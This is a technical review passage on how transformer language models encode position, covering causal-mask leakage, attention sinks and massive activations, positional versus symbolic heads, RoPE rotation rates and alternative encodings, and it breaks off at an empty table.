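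The other source is the token at position 0. The mask allows it to attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head and layer. Its vector at each layer therefore depends only on which token it is. Llama and Mistral models place the same BOS token before every input. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, Ruscio and colleagues found that the vector at position 0 was identical across eight prompts at every layer they measured, while the vector at position 1 varied.

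Later heads that attend to position 0 therefore read a fixed vector, which gives the model a reference point. The vector doesn't encode a token's position by itself, but the amount that a head reads from it can vary with position, as in the counting example above. Qwen models add no BOS token, so what these heads read depends on the first token of the text. The researchers ran Qwen-2.5-3B on 300 prompts that differed only in their first token and recorded the heads' outputs at position 64. In two heads in layer 5, the first token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the output. In a third head it explained only 17%, and in deeper layers the method didn't give usable results.

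The reference is also tied to the BOS token rather than to a fixed position. When the researchers moved that token to position 8, the heavy attention moved with it.

### Measuring the leak

To measure how much absolute position affects a head, Ruscio and colleagues fit two statistical models to its attention scores. The first can use only distance, but it has a separate free value for every distance, so it can fit any pattern that RoPE might produce. The second also includes the positions i and j themselves. The leakage is the extra share of the variation that the second model explains:

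ΔR² = R²(distance and position) − R²(distance only)

For example, a head that always gives the same score at a distance of five tokens has no leakage at that distance. If its scores at that distance rise steadily through the text, ΔR² is positive. The measure uses linear terms for i and j, so it can miss effects that rise and then fall.

The researchers used 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. Averaged over heads, ΔR² was only 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B, although it reached 0.24 in one Mistral head. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, random tokens gave about the same average as real text, so the effect doesn't depend on meaning. The effect was much larger for queries near the start. The table shows the leakage by query position, with and without the causal mask.

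| Query position | Llama, mask | Llama, no mask | Mistral, mask | Mistral, no mask | Qwen, mask | Qwen, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.114 | 0.313 | 0.161 | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.015 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

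Most of the decline happens within the first 25 tokens, as the formula for Zᵢ predicts, but position 0 could also contribute. It is one of five tokens that a query at position 4 can attend to, but one of 201 for a query at position 200, so unusual scores at position 0 would affect early queries most.

Without the mask, every query attends to all 256 tokens, so the sum always has the same number of terms. Ruscio and colleagues therefore infer that the leakage that disappears comes from the mask and the rest comes from the residual stream. By this estimate, the mask accounts for 80% of the leakage at the first five queries in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral.

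These percentages assume that the two sources add up and that removing one leaves the other unchanged. But all three models were trained with the mask, and without it tokens can receive information from later ones, which changes the hidden states that make up the second source. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the sum as approximate. In Llama and Mistral, leakage at positions 5 to 11 rises slightly without the mask, which would give the mask a negative share, though the difference is within the margin of error.

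The overall figures are also inconsistent. In one set of results, 12% of Mistral's leakage remains after the mask is removed, but the average over its layers is 66%. The two figures are 9% and 21% for Qwen, and 35% and 62% for Llama.

The definition also conflicts with one of the study's results. ΔR² applies to scores before the softmax, and Zᵢ enters only afterwards, so removing the mask can change a layer's scores only by changing the hidden states from earlier layers. The first layer has no earlier layers, so its leakage should not change, yet the study reports that about half of Mistral's first-layer leakage disappears. The study may have measured attention weights after the softmax instead, which would better explain the result. If it did use the scores, the "mask share" doesn't measure the effect of Zᵢ directly. The argument that Zᵢ makes attention weights depend on position holds either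 way, because it follows from the formula.

The evidence that RoPE itself isn't the source is clearer. Turning off the rotations, or assigning the rotation rates to the wrong coordinates, raised leakage to 2.1–3.2 times its normal level. RoPE seems to mask some of the position information in the residual stream rather than supply it, although a model altered in these ways is also working far outside its training conditions.

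To test the role of position 0, Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS token's initial vector in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random token. Leakage at the first five queries fell by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. However, they ran this test with the causal mask removed, so position 0 could attend to the whole text and its vector was no longer a fixed function of its token. The experiment shows that the BOS token contributes to the leakage, but not that the fixed vector present in normal use is responsible. When they instead replaced the vector at position 0 in every layer with an average from the middle of the same prompt, leakage rose by 28%. They attribute the rise to the variation between prompts that this replacement introduced.

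Attempts to remove the leakage at a single point mostly failed. In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the residual stream direction that best predicted position reduced the leakage by 3%. Disabling the 52 heads that attend most to position 0 reduced it by 8%, while disabling 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. Deleting a "position direction" found with a probe therefore does not remove position from the model.

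### Why early and late tokens have the most influence

The mask also affects how much each token can influence the prediction. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that stacked causal attention layers favour early tokens, because later tokens keep drawing on vectors that already contain information from earlier ones. RoPE can favour nearby tokens within a layer, but over many layers the bias toward early tokens counteracts this. In the paper's model, which leaves out residual connections, all influence eventually concentrates at position 0. Residual connections explain much of why real models don't behave this way.

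Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the exact pattern for an untrained model. Before training, queries and keys are random, so each token attends about equally to everything it can see. RoPE makes no difference at this stage, because rotating a random vector gives another random vector with the same distribution. Each attention layer then acts like a matrix M that averages all tokens so far. The residual connection carries the old vector forward unchanged, so a full layer is

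N = (1 − α)I + αM

where I leaves every vector as it is and α is the weight on attention. For a text of four tokens, the table shows how much each one contributes to the final token's vector, with α = 1/2 in the last row.

| Layers | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two attention layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
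| Two layers with residual connections | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

After one layer, all four tokens contribute equally to the final token's vector. In the second layer, the final token averages four vectors that are already averages, and position 0 contributes to all of them while position 3 contributes to only one. Adding the residual connection gives the final token a direct route to the output, so influence across positions is U-shaped, with the first and last tokens contributing more than those in the middle.

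For a very long text and H layers of attention alone, the influence at a fraction x of the way through is

(ln(1/x))ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

This is flat for one layer. For two or more it grows without limit towards the start of the text, and halfway through it falls from 0.69 with two layers to 0.06 with four. With residual connections, information can skip attention in some layers. Chowdhury's full formula adds up the routes that pass through attention r times, weighting each group by how common it is:

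Σᵣ C(H, r) αʳ (1 − α)ᴴ⁻ʳ (ln(1/x))ʳ⁻¹ / (r − 1)!, for r from 1 to H

Here C(H, r) is the number of ways to choose r layers out of H. The final token also gets (1 − α)ᴴ from the route that skips attention in every layer.

Chowdhury describes the middle as a "dead zone" where influence shrinks as 1/(H − 1)!, but that rate applies only to the route through attention in every layer. Chowdhury also notes that routes with few attention steps keep the middle's influence well above that level. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B, the peak influence was about 100 times the lowest. The predicted and measured shapes had a rank correlation of 0.99, and removing RoPE left the shape almost unchanged.

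The formula's result also depends heavily on α. With α = 1/2 and 24 layers, the route that skips attention in every layer carries only one part in 17 million, so the peak at the end nearly vanishes. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, therefore measured the balance between attention and the residual connection in each layer of ten trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. From these measurements, they predicted how strongly each input token affects the output, then compared their predictions with how much the model's output actually changed when they made small changes to each token's vector.

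Their error measure is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. It averaged 0.09 with the measured balance, 0.60 with a fixed half-and-half mix and 0.62 with attention alone. For the ALiBi models, the researchers removed all content from the attention scores and still got close agreement. At least in those models, then, the mask, the distance bias and the residual connections produce most of the average pattern.

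Herasimchyk and colleagues also changed the balance directly by multiplying every attention layer's output by 0.8 or 1.2. Weaker attention should shift influence from the first tokens to the last, and stronger attention should do the opposite. All 24 measured shifts went in the predicted direction, although most were smaller than predicted and four were too small to distinguish from zero.

### Does the U-shape explain failures in the middle of long inputs?

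In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude did best when that document came near the beginning or the end, an effect now known as "lost in the middle". The accuracy curve has a similar shape to the influence curve, and Chowdhury calls the effect structurally inevitable in deep causal transformers.

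The proof covers only untrained models that attend evenly to everything, whereas a trained head can give nearly all its attention to one relevant token in the middle. Huan and Yuan (2026) give a more general analysis in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, where a U-shape appears only under certain conditions. They conclude that neither the mask nor the residual connections force a U-shape on their own, since the outcome also depends on the trained weights, the data and how the model produces its output.

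For trained models, Chowdhury relies on measurements. The U-shape was still there in the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, and the ratio of its peak to its lowest point had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury explains this by arguing that tokens in the middle also receive weaker training signals, so the model learns to use them more slowly. But recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one, so a well-trained model should give them more influence anyway. The measurements also showed sharp peaks in the middle of the text where one document ended and another began, so training does teach the model to pick out particular places there.

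Influence also differs from retrieval. Both studies measure how much a small change to a token alters the model's final state or prediction, averaged over many texts. Tokens in the middle of a text could have little influence on average, and the model could still retrieve a fact from them when a question requires it. Chowdhury doesn't claim that the measure predicts retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work. Neither study tested texts longer than 2,048 tokens, which is short by current standards.

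Hsieh and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2024. They found that attention in language models follows a U-shape, highest at the start and end of the input, regardless of how relevant each passage is. When they estimated this positional bias and subtracted it, the models used information in the middle significantly better. The improvement shows that positional bias causes some of the failures and that the models could still access the information.

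## Which attention heads follow position and which follow content?

Some attention heads depend far more on position than others. Positional heads attend to tokens based on their place in the sequence, and symbolic heads based on their content. Many heads use both, and the balance can change with the prompt.

### Previous-token heads and induction heads

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. In "Dr Patel met Dr", with tokens at positions 0 to 3, an induction head at position 3 attends to "Patel" and raises its logit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads as heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and make that token more likely to come next (copying).

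An induction head needs help from an earlier layer, because nothing in the token "Patel" itself shows that "Dr" came before it. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) sets out two ways of supplying this information:

| Mechanism | Earlier head | Induction head at position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | At position 1, attends to position 0 and copies the content "Dr" | Matches its own "Dr" with the "Dr" now in the key at position 1 |
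| Q-composition | At position 3, attends to the other "Dr" and copies its position, 0 | Shifts that position forward by one and attends to position 1 |

In K-composition, a previous-token head's output enters the induction head's key, and the induction head matches content. In Q-composition, an earlier head matches content, its output enters the induction head's query, and the induction head attends by position. So an induction head can follow either content or position. Q-composition occurs in GPT-2, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* points out that it can't occur in models that add no position information to the residual stream.

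*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) shows the K-composition pair forming in a small transformer trained to copy. By step 200, when the loss had dropped, the heads in layer 0 attended to the previous token and those in layer 1 attended to the token after the match. No head showed either pattern at step 120.

In larger models, the evidence comes from disabling heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled the eight strongest previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, and accuracy on an artificial induction test fell from 4.05% to zero. Disabling random heads left it at 4.40%. However, the starting accuracy was very low, and the contrast with random heads was less clear in another model, OLMoE, where disabling previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30% and disabling random heads lowered it to 1.30%.

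### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

The main previous-token heads in GPT-2 small still attend to the previous token when every ten neighbouring positions share one averaged position vector, and the model's output hardly changes. These heads therefore don't depend on exactly matching each position with the one before it, though GPT-2's separate vector for every position would make that possible.

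The finer information comes from the causal mask, because early heads leave traces of position when they spread their attention evenly. Head 11 in layer 4, the sharpest previous-token head, breaks down when every fifth token can't attend to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, even with the position vectors intact.

Several heads in layers 1 to 3 use an indirect method. Their scores rise with token position, and the mask removes everything after the current token. That would leave the current token with the highest score, but these heads also lower the score of any token that matches the current one.

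Suppose the query is at position 3 and the scores for positions 0 to 3 start at 0, 1, 2 and 3. A penalty of 3 for tokens that match the query's token reduces the last score to 0, so position 2 has the highest score and gets 61% of the attention. If the tokens at positions 2 and 3 are the same word, the penalty applies to both. Position 2 then gets only 7%, and position 1 gets 53%. GPT-2's heads make this kind of error on repeated tokens, so a head that looks purely positional on ordinary text can depend on content.

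Head 11 in layer 4 combines the output of these earlier heads and gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. Later layers also get information about the previous token from other sources. Redirecting this head's attention to a different token changes what GPT-2 copies only if the head's output is also doubled.

### Fast and slow rotations in Gemma 7B

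A RoPE model can build a previous-token head directly from the rotations. Suppose every key is the same vector v, so content makes no difference, and the query is v turned back by the angle of one token. For a single pair of coordinates, the score is then

|v|² cos((j − i + 1)θ)

which is highest at j = i − 1, the previous token. How sharp the peak is depends on the rotation rate θ. With |v|² = 10 and θ = 1, the previous token scores 4.6 more than its neighbours, which gives it about 100 times their weight. With θ = 0.01, |v|² would have to be about 92,000 to produce the same gap. A single fast pair also peaks again further back, so a real head needs several.

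Barbero and colleagues found heads of this kind in Gemma 7B, a Google model with 16 heads per layer. They measured the average length of each coordinate pair in the queries and keys, since the product of the two lengths limits how much the pair can add to a score. In most of the model the slow pairs were by far the longest, but two heads in the first layer used the fast pairs. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token, whatever the tokens are.

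They also proved that a head without positional encoding can't learn either pattern. In a text that repeats a single token, all the keys are identical, so the head gives them all the same score. The proof doesn't rule out previous-token heads in later layers of a NoPE model on ordinary text, because by then the causal mask has introduced some information about position.

A head that attends to apostrophes seems to use both fast and slow pairs. In "I'm", the token "m" attends to the apostrophe just before it, while tokens that don't directly follow an apostrophe attend to the BOS token. Barbero and colleagues think the fast pairs detect an apostrophe in the previous position and a band of slow pairs handles the BOS token.

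The case for p-RoPE, which stops the slow rotations, includes a proof that a head with a single rotating pair can't keep its attention on a target in a long enough text. In trained models with 8,000-token contexts, the gain was small. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was 4.463 with ordinary RoPE, 4.441 with the slowest quarter of the pairs stopped, and 4.459 with the fastest quarter stopped. On a second dataset, stopping the slowest quarter made almost no difference (6.442 against 6.443), and stopping the fastest made results worse. So the slow rotations seem dispensable at this length, but the experiment didn't include longer texts, where the benefit should be largest according to this argument.

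### Testing a head by moving the tokens

Looking at attention patterns isn't enough to classify a head, because a token's content and position usually go together in a prompt. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, define the two kinds of behaviour by what happens when the earlier tokens change places. Let s(x, j) be the score that the last token's query gives to content x at position j, and let π be any reordering of the earlier positions. On a given input, a head is

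- positional if s(x_π(j), j) = s(xⱼ, j), so each place keeps its score whatever content moves into it
- symbolic if s(xⱼ, π(j)) = s(xⱼ, j), so each token keeps its score wherever it goes

A head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives every earlier token the same score. For example, suppose "dog bites man" is followed by a fourth token that supplies the query. If the head is positional, "dog" at position 0 scores the same as "bites" would at position 0. If the head is also symbolic, "bites" would score the same at position 0 as it does at position 1, its actual position. So "dog" and "bites" have equal scores, and the same argument applies to "man".

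Urrutia and colleagues' exclusion theorem extends this to heads that only roughly satisfy the conditions:

variance of the scores ≤ P + S

P is the average squared change in a position's score when the tokens are rearranged, so P is zero for a positional head. S is the average squared change in a token's score when that token moves, so S is zero for a symbolic head. The table shows three heads that all give "dog", "bites" and "man" scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the original order.

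| What sets the score | Variance | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 2/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Content only | 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| Half position, half content | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

For the mixed head, P and S sum to exactly the variance, so no head with these scores could have a smaller total. A head can be close to both definitions only if its scores are nearly equal, which means its attention is nearly uniform.

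Testing every reordering of a long prompt is impossible, so the researchers swapped two blocks of text at a time. They used cosine similarity to compare the average attention on the two places before and after each swap, and gave more weight to swaps that moved more attention. The positional score compares the new pair of averages with the old pair, and the symbolic score compares it with the old pair in reverse order. For example, suppose two blocks receive averages of 0.08 and 0.01. If the averages stay in place after the swap, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.25. If they trade places, the scores are reversed. If both blocks receive the same average throughout, both scores are 1.

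The prompts listed 256 people and their favourite colours, one per line, as in "Alice likes the color Red", and ended with a question about one of them. The researchers swapped lines among nine evenly spaced places and tested Gemma-2-2B, two Llama-3.2 models and two Qwen2 models. In Gemma, early heads tended to be positional and later ones symbolic. Symbolic behaviour dominated when the question was about the first person in the list, but behaviour became more positional as the answer moved towards the end. The labels therefore describe how a head behaves on a particular prompt, and a study that always puts the answer in the same place could misclassify the head.

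The scores also don't isolate a head from the layers before it, because the swap happens in the prompt and a token's vector may already carry traces of its new position by the later layers. Cosine similarity ignores size, so a head that puts 99% of its attention on the previous token is scored on how it distributes the remaining 1% over the list.

### Does fast mean position and slow mean content?

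Urrutia and colleagues also calculated the two scores separately for each RoPE pair in every head. Slow pairs behaved symbolically and faster ones positionally, which extends Barbero and colleagues' finding from a few heads to whole models. The fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which means their attention was nearly uniform. The averaging may contribute to this, because a line of the list has about six tokens and the fastest pair makes a full turn in about six tokens, so its peaks and troughs would largely cancel within a block.

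A test of cause and effect used tiny trained models with one layer, one head and one RoPE pair, whose rotation rate was fixed in advance. Each input had 32 tokens and a query, and the rates ranged from zero to one full turn over the whole input. One task was to return the symbol at a given position, and the other was to return the number attached to a given symbol. The position task needed the faster rates, and the symbol task needed the slower ones.

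Accuracy also depended on where the answer was in the input. When the rotation was too slow for the position task, accuracy was lowest in the middle, where the target has close competitors on both sides. When the rotation was too fast for the symbol task, accuracy was lowest at the ends, because the best available solution lines up queries and keys at the middle. A third task asked for the number attached to the last occurrence of a repeated symbol. Models with one pair failed, but models with one unrotated pair and one slowly rotating pair could solve it by using the first to match the symbol and the second to favour the later copy.

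The fastest rate in these experiments was 0.19 radians per token, far below RoPE's maximum of 1. A rate that is slow in a long text can therefore be fast enough to separate positions in a short one.

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, argue that the training data determine which rates a model uses. They point out that even a slow pair changes the score with distance, though more gradually. At a rate of 0.0001, a perfect content match loses about 30% of its score at a distance of 8,000 tokens.

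Their theory uses 1 − cos(θr) to measure how well a pair separates distance r from distance zero. This contrast grows until the pair has made half a turn and then shrinks, so distances on either side of that point become hard to tell apart. If the relevant information lies within W tokens, the fastest rate without this ambiguity is θ = π/W, which is 0.098 for W = 32 and 0.0015 for W = 2,048. Data with longer dependencies should therefore push a model towards slower pairs, even for purely positional work.

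Wu and colleagues tested this with two-layer models on sequences of noisy numbers. The numbers in each block shared a hidden value, and the model always had to predict the one 16 places back. As they increased the block length B from 32 to 2,048, the model's average rate fell roughly as 3.02/B, close to the predicted π/B. In 12-layer models trained on generated maths problems, longer problems also led to lower rates. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the pairs contributed almost equally before training but unequally afterwards. The unequal pattern was nearly the same for general instructions as for maths.

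These results show that a pair's slowness is not enough to conclude that it carries only content. But the theory covers only how well a pair distinguishes distances, so models may also use slow pairs to match content. A single pair can do both, since its angle has little effect between neighbouring tokens but a large effect across a long document.

In the same study, Wu and colleagues trained a model on lists of eight pairs in which the relevant pair was always in the middle. Tests at that length can't identify the positional mechanism, because a head that attends to the middle and a head that attends a fixed distance back behave identically. On lists of 16 pairs, the model attended a fixed distance back. When the researchers halved all the rotation rates, as position interpolation does, its attention moved towards the middle. Whether interpolation helps therefore depends on whether the relevant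 distances grow with the text. In Llama-2-7B, it extended simple arithmetic beyond the training length but reduced accuracy at all lengths, because each sum still depends on exact local positions.

### How the two kinds of head emerge in training

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues tracked attention heads through training. They trained a model with the GPT-J design, 12 layers and one head per layer on two tasks that require following up to four links. In the number task, each number says how many places to go back, until the path reaches a letter. In the letter task, each pair of letters names the first letter of an earlier pair, so the model has to find the next link by its content.

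Both scores started high in every head, because untrained heads attend almost uniformly. By the time accuracy peaked, the heads had become "pure", with one score high and the other low. The number task required positional heads to follow the links and symbolic heads to carry the answer through the remaining layers, while the letter task required only symbolic heads. The model learned the number task one link at a time as more positional heads formed. It learned all four lengths of the letter task almost together, once a symbolic head formed in the last layer. Success coincided with the formation of pure heads, but the study didn't block them from forming to see whether the model could succeed without them.

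The researchers then worked out why the two kinds of head might cope differently with longer inputs. They built a one-pair head for each task by hand and calculated an upper limit on the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. To point to any of n positions, the positional head has to fit n directions into one circle. Neighbouring directions are then at most 2π/n apart, and the gap can't exceed about 2π²/n². The symbolic head has to fit in only as many directions as there are letters, however long the input is. With eight letters and a slow rotation of 0.0027, the limits are:

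| Input length | Positional head | Symbolic head |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.077 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

The symbolic advantage depends on a small, fixed alphabet, because more letters would also crowd the circle. Real heads have many pairs, so these limits don't apply to them directly.

The trained models still behaved as predicted. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, but the number task barely worked beyond the training length. On one-link versions of the puzzles at length 100, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (with reasoning turned off) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 all scored above 65% on letters and below 10% on numbers. This matches the theory, but a closed model's accuracy doesn't reveal which heads it used, and counting back 50 places may be hard for other reasons.

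A transformer can also concentrate its processing of position in very few heads. Gu and colleagues call their RoPE model's reliance on a single first-layer head the "single-head deposit pattern". They didn't find this pattern when a RoPE model counted words, a task where position didn't matter. They also didn't find it in the NoPE model on the distance task, but that model failed the task, so it had almost no accuracy to lose.

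Models with RoPE in only one or two heads did nearly as well on the distance task as models with RoPE in all of them, so one positional head can be enough. When Gu and colleagues added absolute position vectors at the input, positional processing spread across heads in the first layer but became concentrated again in deeper layers. They explain this by showing that, under simplifying assumptions, a head with a small early advantage receives a stronger training signal, and the difference grows as the signal passes back through the layers.

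It is unclear how far this extends to language models. Gemma 7B is at least similar, with two clearly positional heads in its first layer. In GPT-2 small, which uses absolute position vectors, 69 of the 144 heads attend more on average to the previous token than to a token at any other distance. In models where only a few heads follow position, averaging over all heads would hide this.

### Encodings that separate "what" from "where"

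In ordinary RoPE, content can shift the distance at which a match is strongest. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, remove this shift. Their encoding, PoPE, calculates the score as

Σ_c softplus(q_c) softplus(k_c) cos((j − i)θ_c + δ_c)

where c runs over single coordinates instead of pairs. The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), makes every value positive, so content sets only the strength of each term. The learned offset δ_c sets the distance at which the term peaks, and it is the same for all tokens.

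They tested PoPE and RoPE on a task that gives the model a string, a character in it and an offset, such as three places to the left of "z". The model has to find the character by content and then move by position. PoPE reached 94.8% accuracy and RoPE 11.2%. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that RoPE did best at reporting the distance between two words, because PoPE also multiplies content by distance. Unlike in RoPE, content in PoPE doesn't change which distance scores highest.

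The benefit for ordinary text is much smaller. At 774 million parameters, PoPE lowered perplexity from 15.85 to 15.45. The PoPE model had large values in its fast coordinates in every layer except the first, whereas the RoPE model relied on a few rotation rates. The concentration in slow pairs therefore depends on the encoding as well as the data.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also reported that PoPE kept working on texts ten times longer than those in training. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (Lévy, Videau and colleagues, 2026) found a limit to this in a larger comparison of 1-billion-parameter models, trained with different encodings on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Within that length, all the trained encodings that kept position information had perplexities between 17.2 and 17.5. At positions 8,000 to 16,000, perplexity exceeded 450 for RoPE with a base of 500,000 and rose to 42.9 for PoPE.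 It stayed near 19 for HoPE, which does not rotate pairs that would make less than one full turn within the training length.

The researchers' own encoding, DaRoPE, did too. It leaves the fast pairs alone, and each head rotates the slow ones by a number it calculates from the token's hidden state, together with a learned amount of the token's true position. In "the cat is a feline", for instance, "cat" and "feline" could get similar numbers and so match as if they were neighbours. In a pair of 50-billion-parameter models, DaRoPE averaged 54.7 on 15 short tasks and HoPE averaged 54.3. On answering questions from several documents, DaRoPE scored 21.1 and HoPE 14.6, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

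PoPE should make a head easier to analyse, because the distance at which each coordinate peaks no longer depends on the tokens. DaRoPE makes analysis harder, because the angle of a slow pair depends on content as well as position. Neither encoding removes the position information that the causal mask leaves in the residual stream, so even in PoPE the strength of a match can vary with a token's position in the text.

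## Why do models attend so heavily to the first token?

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B attends to the BOS token whenever the previous token isn't an apostrophe. Many heads similarly put most of their attention on position 0 unless a token they respond to is present. A token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its content is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) adds that a sink must also carry little information, because high attention alone could mean that a token is relevant. The paper cites a finding that the first token gets more attention than any other in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models.

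Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named this effect the "attention sink" in 2023 while developing StreamingLLM, a method for running a model on text of unlimited length. A model can save memory by storing the keys and values of only recent tokens. This worked until the first few tokens dropped out of the store, when perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude (recounted in Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). Permanently storing the first four tokens' keys and values solved the problem, even though those tokens carried almost no meaning.

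### How a sink forms in Llama-type models

Attention sinks in Llama-type models normally depend on massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise and how later heads use them.

The process starts with the causal mask. Because position 0 attends only to itself, every head applies the same linear transformation to its vector in every prompt. In Llama-2-7B, the first two attention layers turn the vector of almost any token at position 0 towards one particular direction, s. The MLP in the second layer then amplifies whatever points that way. This kind of MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. In the affected coordinates, the output is approximately

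λₖ(s·x)²

where x is the token's vector and λₖ is the gain for coordinate k. Doubling the match with s therefore quadruples the output. Only a few coordinates have a very large gain. They all respond to the same direction, so they grow together and in nearly fixed proportions.

These values stay in the residual stream through most of the model, until an MLP in the second-to-last layer cancels them by adding roughly the opposite values. The layers in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates.

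Sun and colleagues also tested every token in the vocabulary at position 0 in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens produced massive activations there, but few did at later positions. The exceptions were mostly characters that rarely appeared in the training data.

Attention heads never receive the huge values directly. Before each attention layer and each MLP, these models rescale the residual vector to a standard length, a step that the simplified formulas in earlier sections left out:

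RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

Here d is the number of coordinates and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The table applies the formula to two made-up tokens with four coordinates each. The first two coordinates hold massive activations and the last two hold content.

| Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|
| (1000, −500, 3, 1) | (1.79, −0.89, 0.005, 0.002) |
| (2000, −1000, −2, 4) | (1.79, −0.89, −0.002, 0.004) |

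The two tokens differ in content, but the rescaling nearly removes that difference. Each later head therefore computes nearly the same key for every token with massive activations. If a head's usual queries match this key better than they match ordinary keys, the head has a sink. In heads without a sink, the queries match both kinds of key about equally well.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why attending only to itself makes position 0 unusual. At later positions, a head averages many value vectors, and their differences partly cancel. Position 0 has only one value vector, so nothing cancels and its output stays further from the typical output. To test this, Li, Jiang and colleagues changed the mask in Llama-2-7B so that the token at position 10 could attend only to itself. That token became a new sink, even though they left the mask for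 later tokens unchanged. The same happened in Llama-3-8B.

In a second test they kept the normal mask and exaggerated the difference between the attention output o at position 10 and the average output μ:

o′ = μ + λ(o − μ)

As λ increased, position 10 drew more attention. Multiplying all of o by λ did not produce a sink, so a long vector alone isn't enough to create one. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the MLP responds to a particular direction.

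Some full stops and newlines in the middle of a text go through the same process. According to Sun and colleagues, early heads at these positions attend mostly to the current token, much as at position 0. Li and colleagues suggest that long runs of one repeated word have a similar effect, because averaging identical vectors doesn't cancel any part of them out.

### Can a model have one without the other?

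Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, mostly on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. The table shows the share of heads with a sink and the size of the largest activation.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each attention layer and MLP | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
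| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Squashing each coordinate separately instead of normalizing | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only at positions of about 1,000 to 4,000 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Training loss only at positions of about 2,000 to 4,000 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| Heads with 8 coordinates instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

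Changing the normalization removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks in place. The model that squashed each coordinate separately had the most sinks in this table, and they were still on the first token. Training only on late positions produced few sinks but massive activations up to ten times larger than usual. Small heads reduced both sinks and massive activations, probably because a head needs enough coordinates to separate the sink's key from all the others.

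These results come from new training runs, so they show that a model can learn another way to make a sink, but not that massive activations do nothing in models that already have them. Sun and colleagues also judged quality by perplexity on ordinary web text, which is weak evidence of how well a model handles tasks such as finding a fact in a long document.

### Does the position or the token make the sink?

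GPT-2 has two features that Llama lacks. It adds a position vector to each token, and it adds a learned constant b, the query bias, to every query in a head. The attention score therefore has an extra term:

(Qxᵢ + b)·kⱼ = Qxᵢ·kⱼ + b·kⱼ

The term b·kⱼ doesn't depend on the query's token or position, so if it is large for one key, every later token attends more to that key. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that it is unusually large at position 0 in most of the deeper layers. The cause is the position vector for position 0, which the first layer's MLP turns into massive activations in three coordinates (138, 378 and 447). The key matrices then map those coordinates onto the query bias.

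The researchers changed each part of this circuit in turn, using 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each passage to position 0, across all heads in layers 4 to 11 of the 12-layer model.

| Change | Attention to position 0 |
|---|---|
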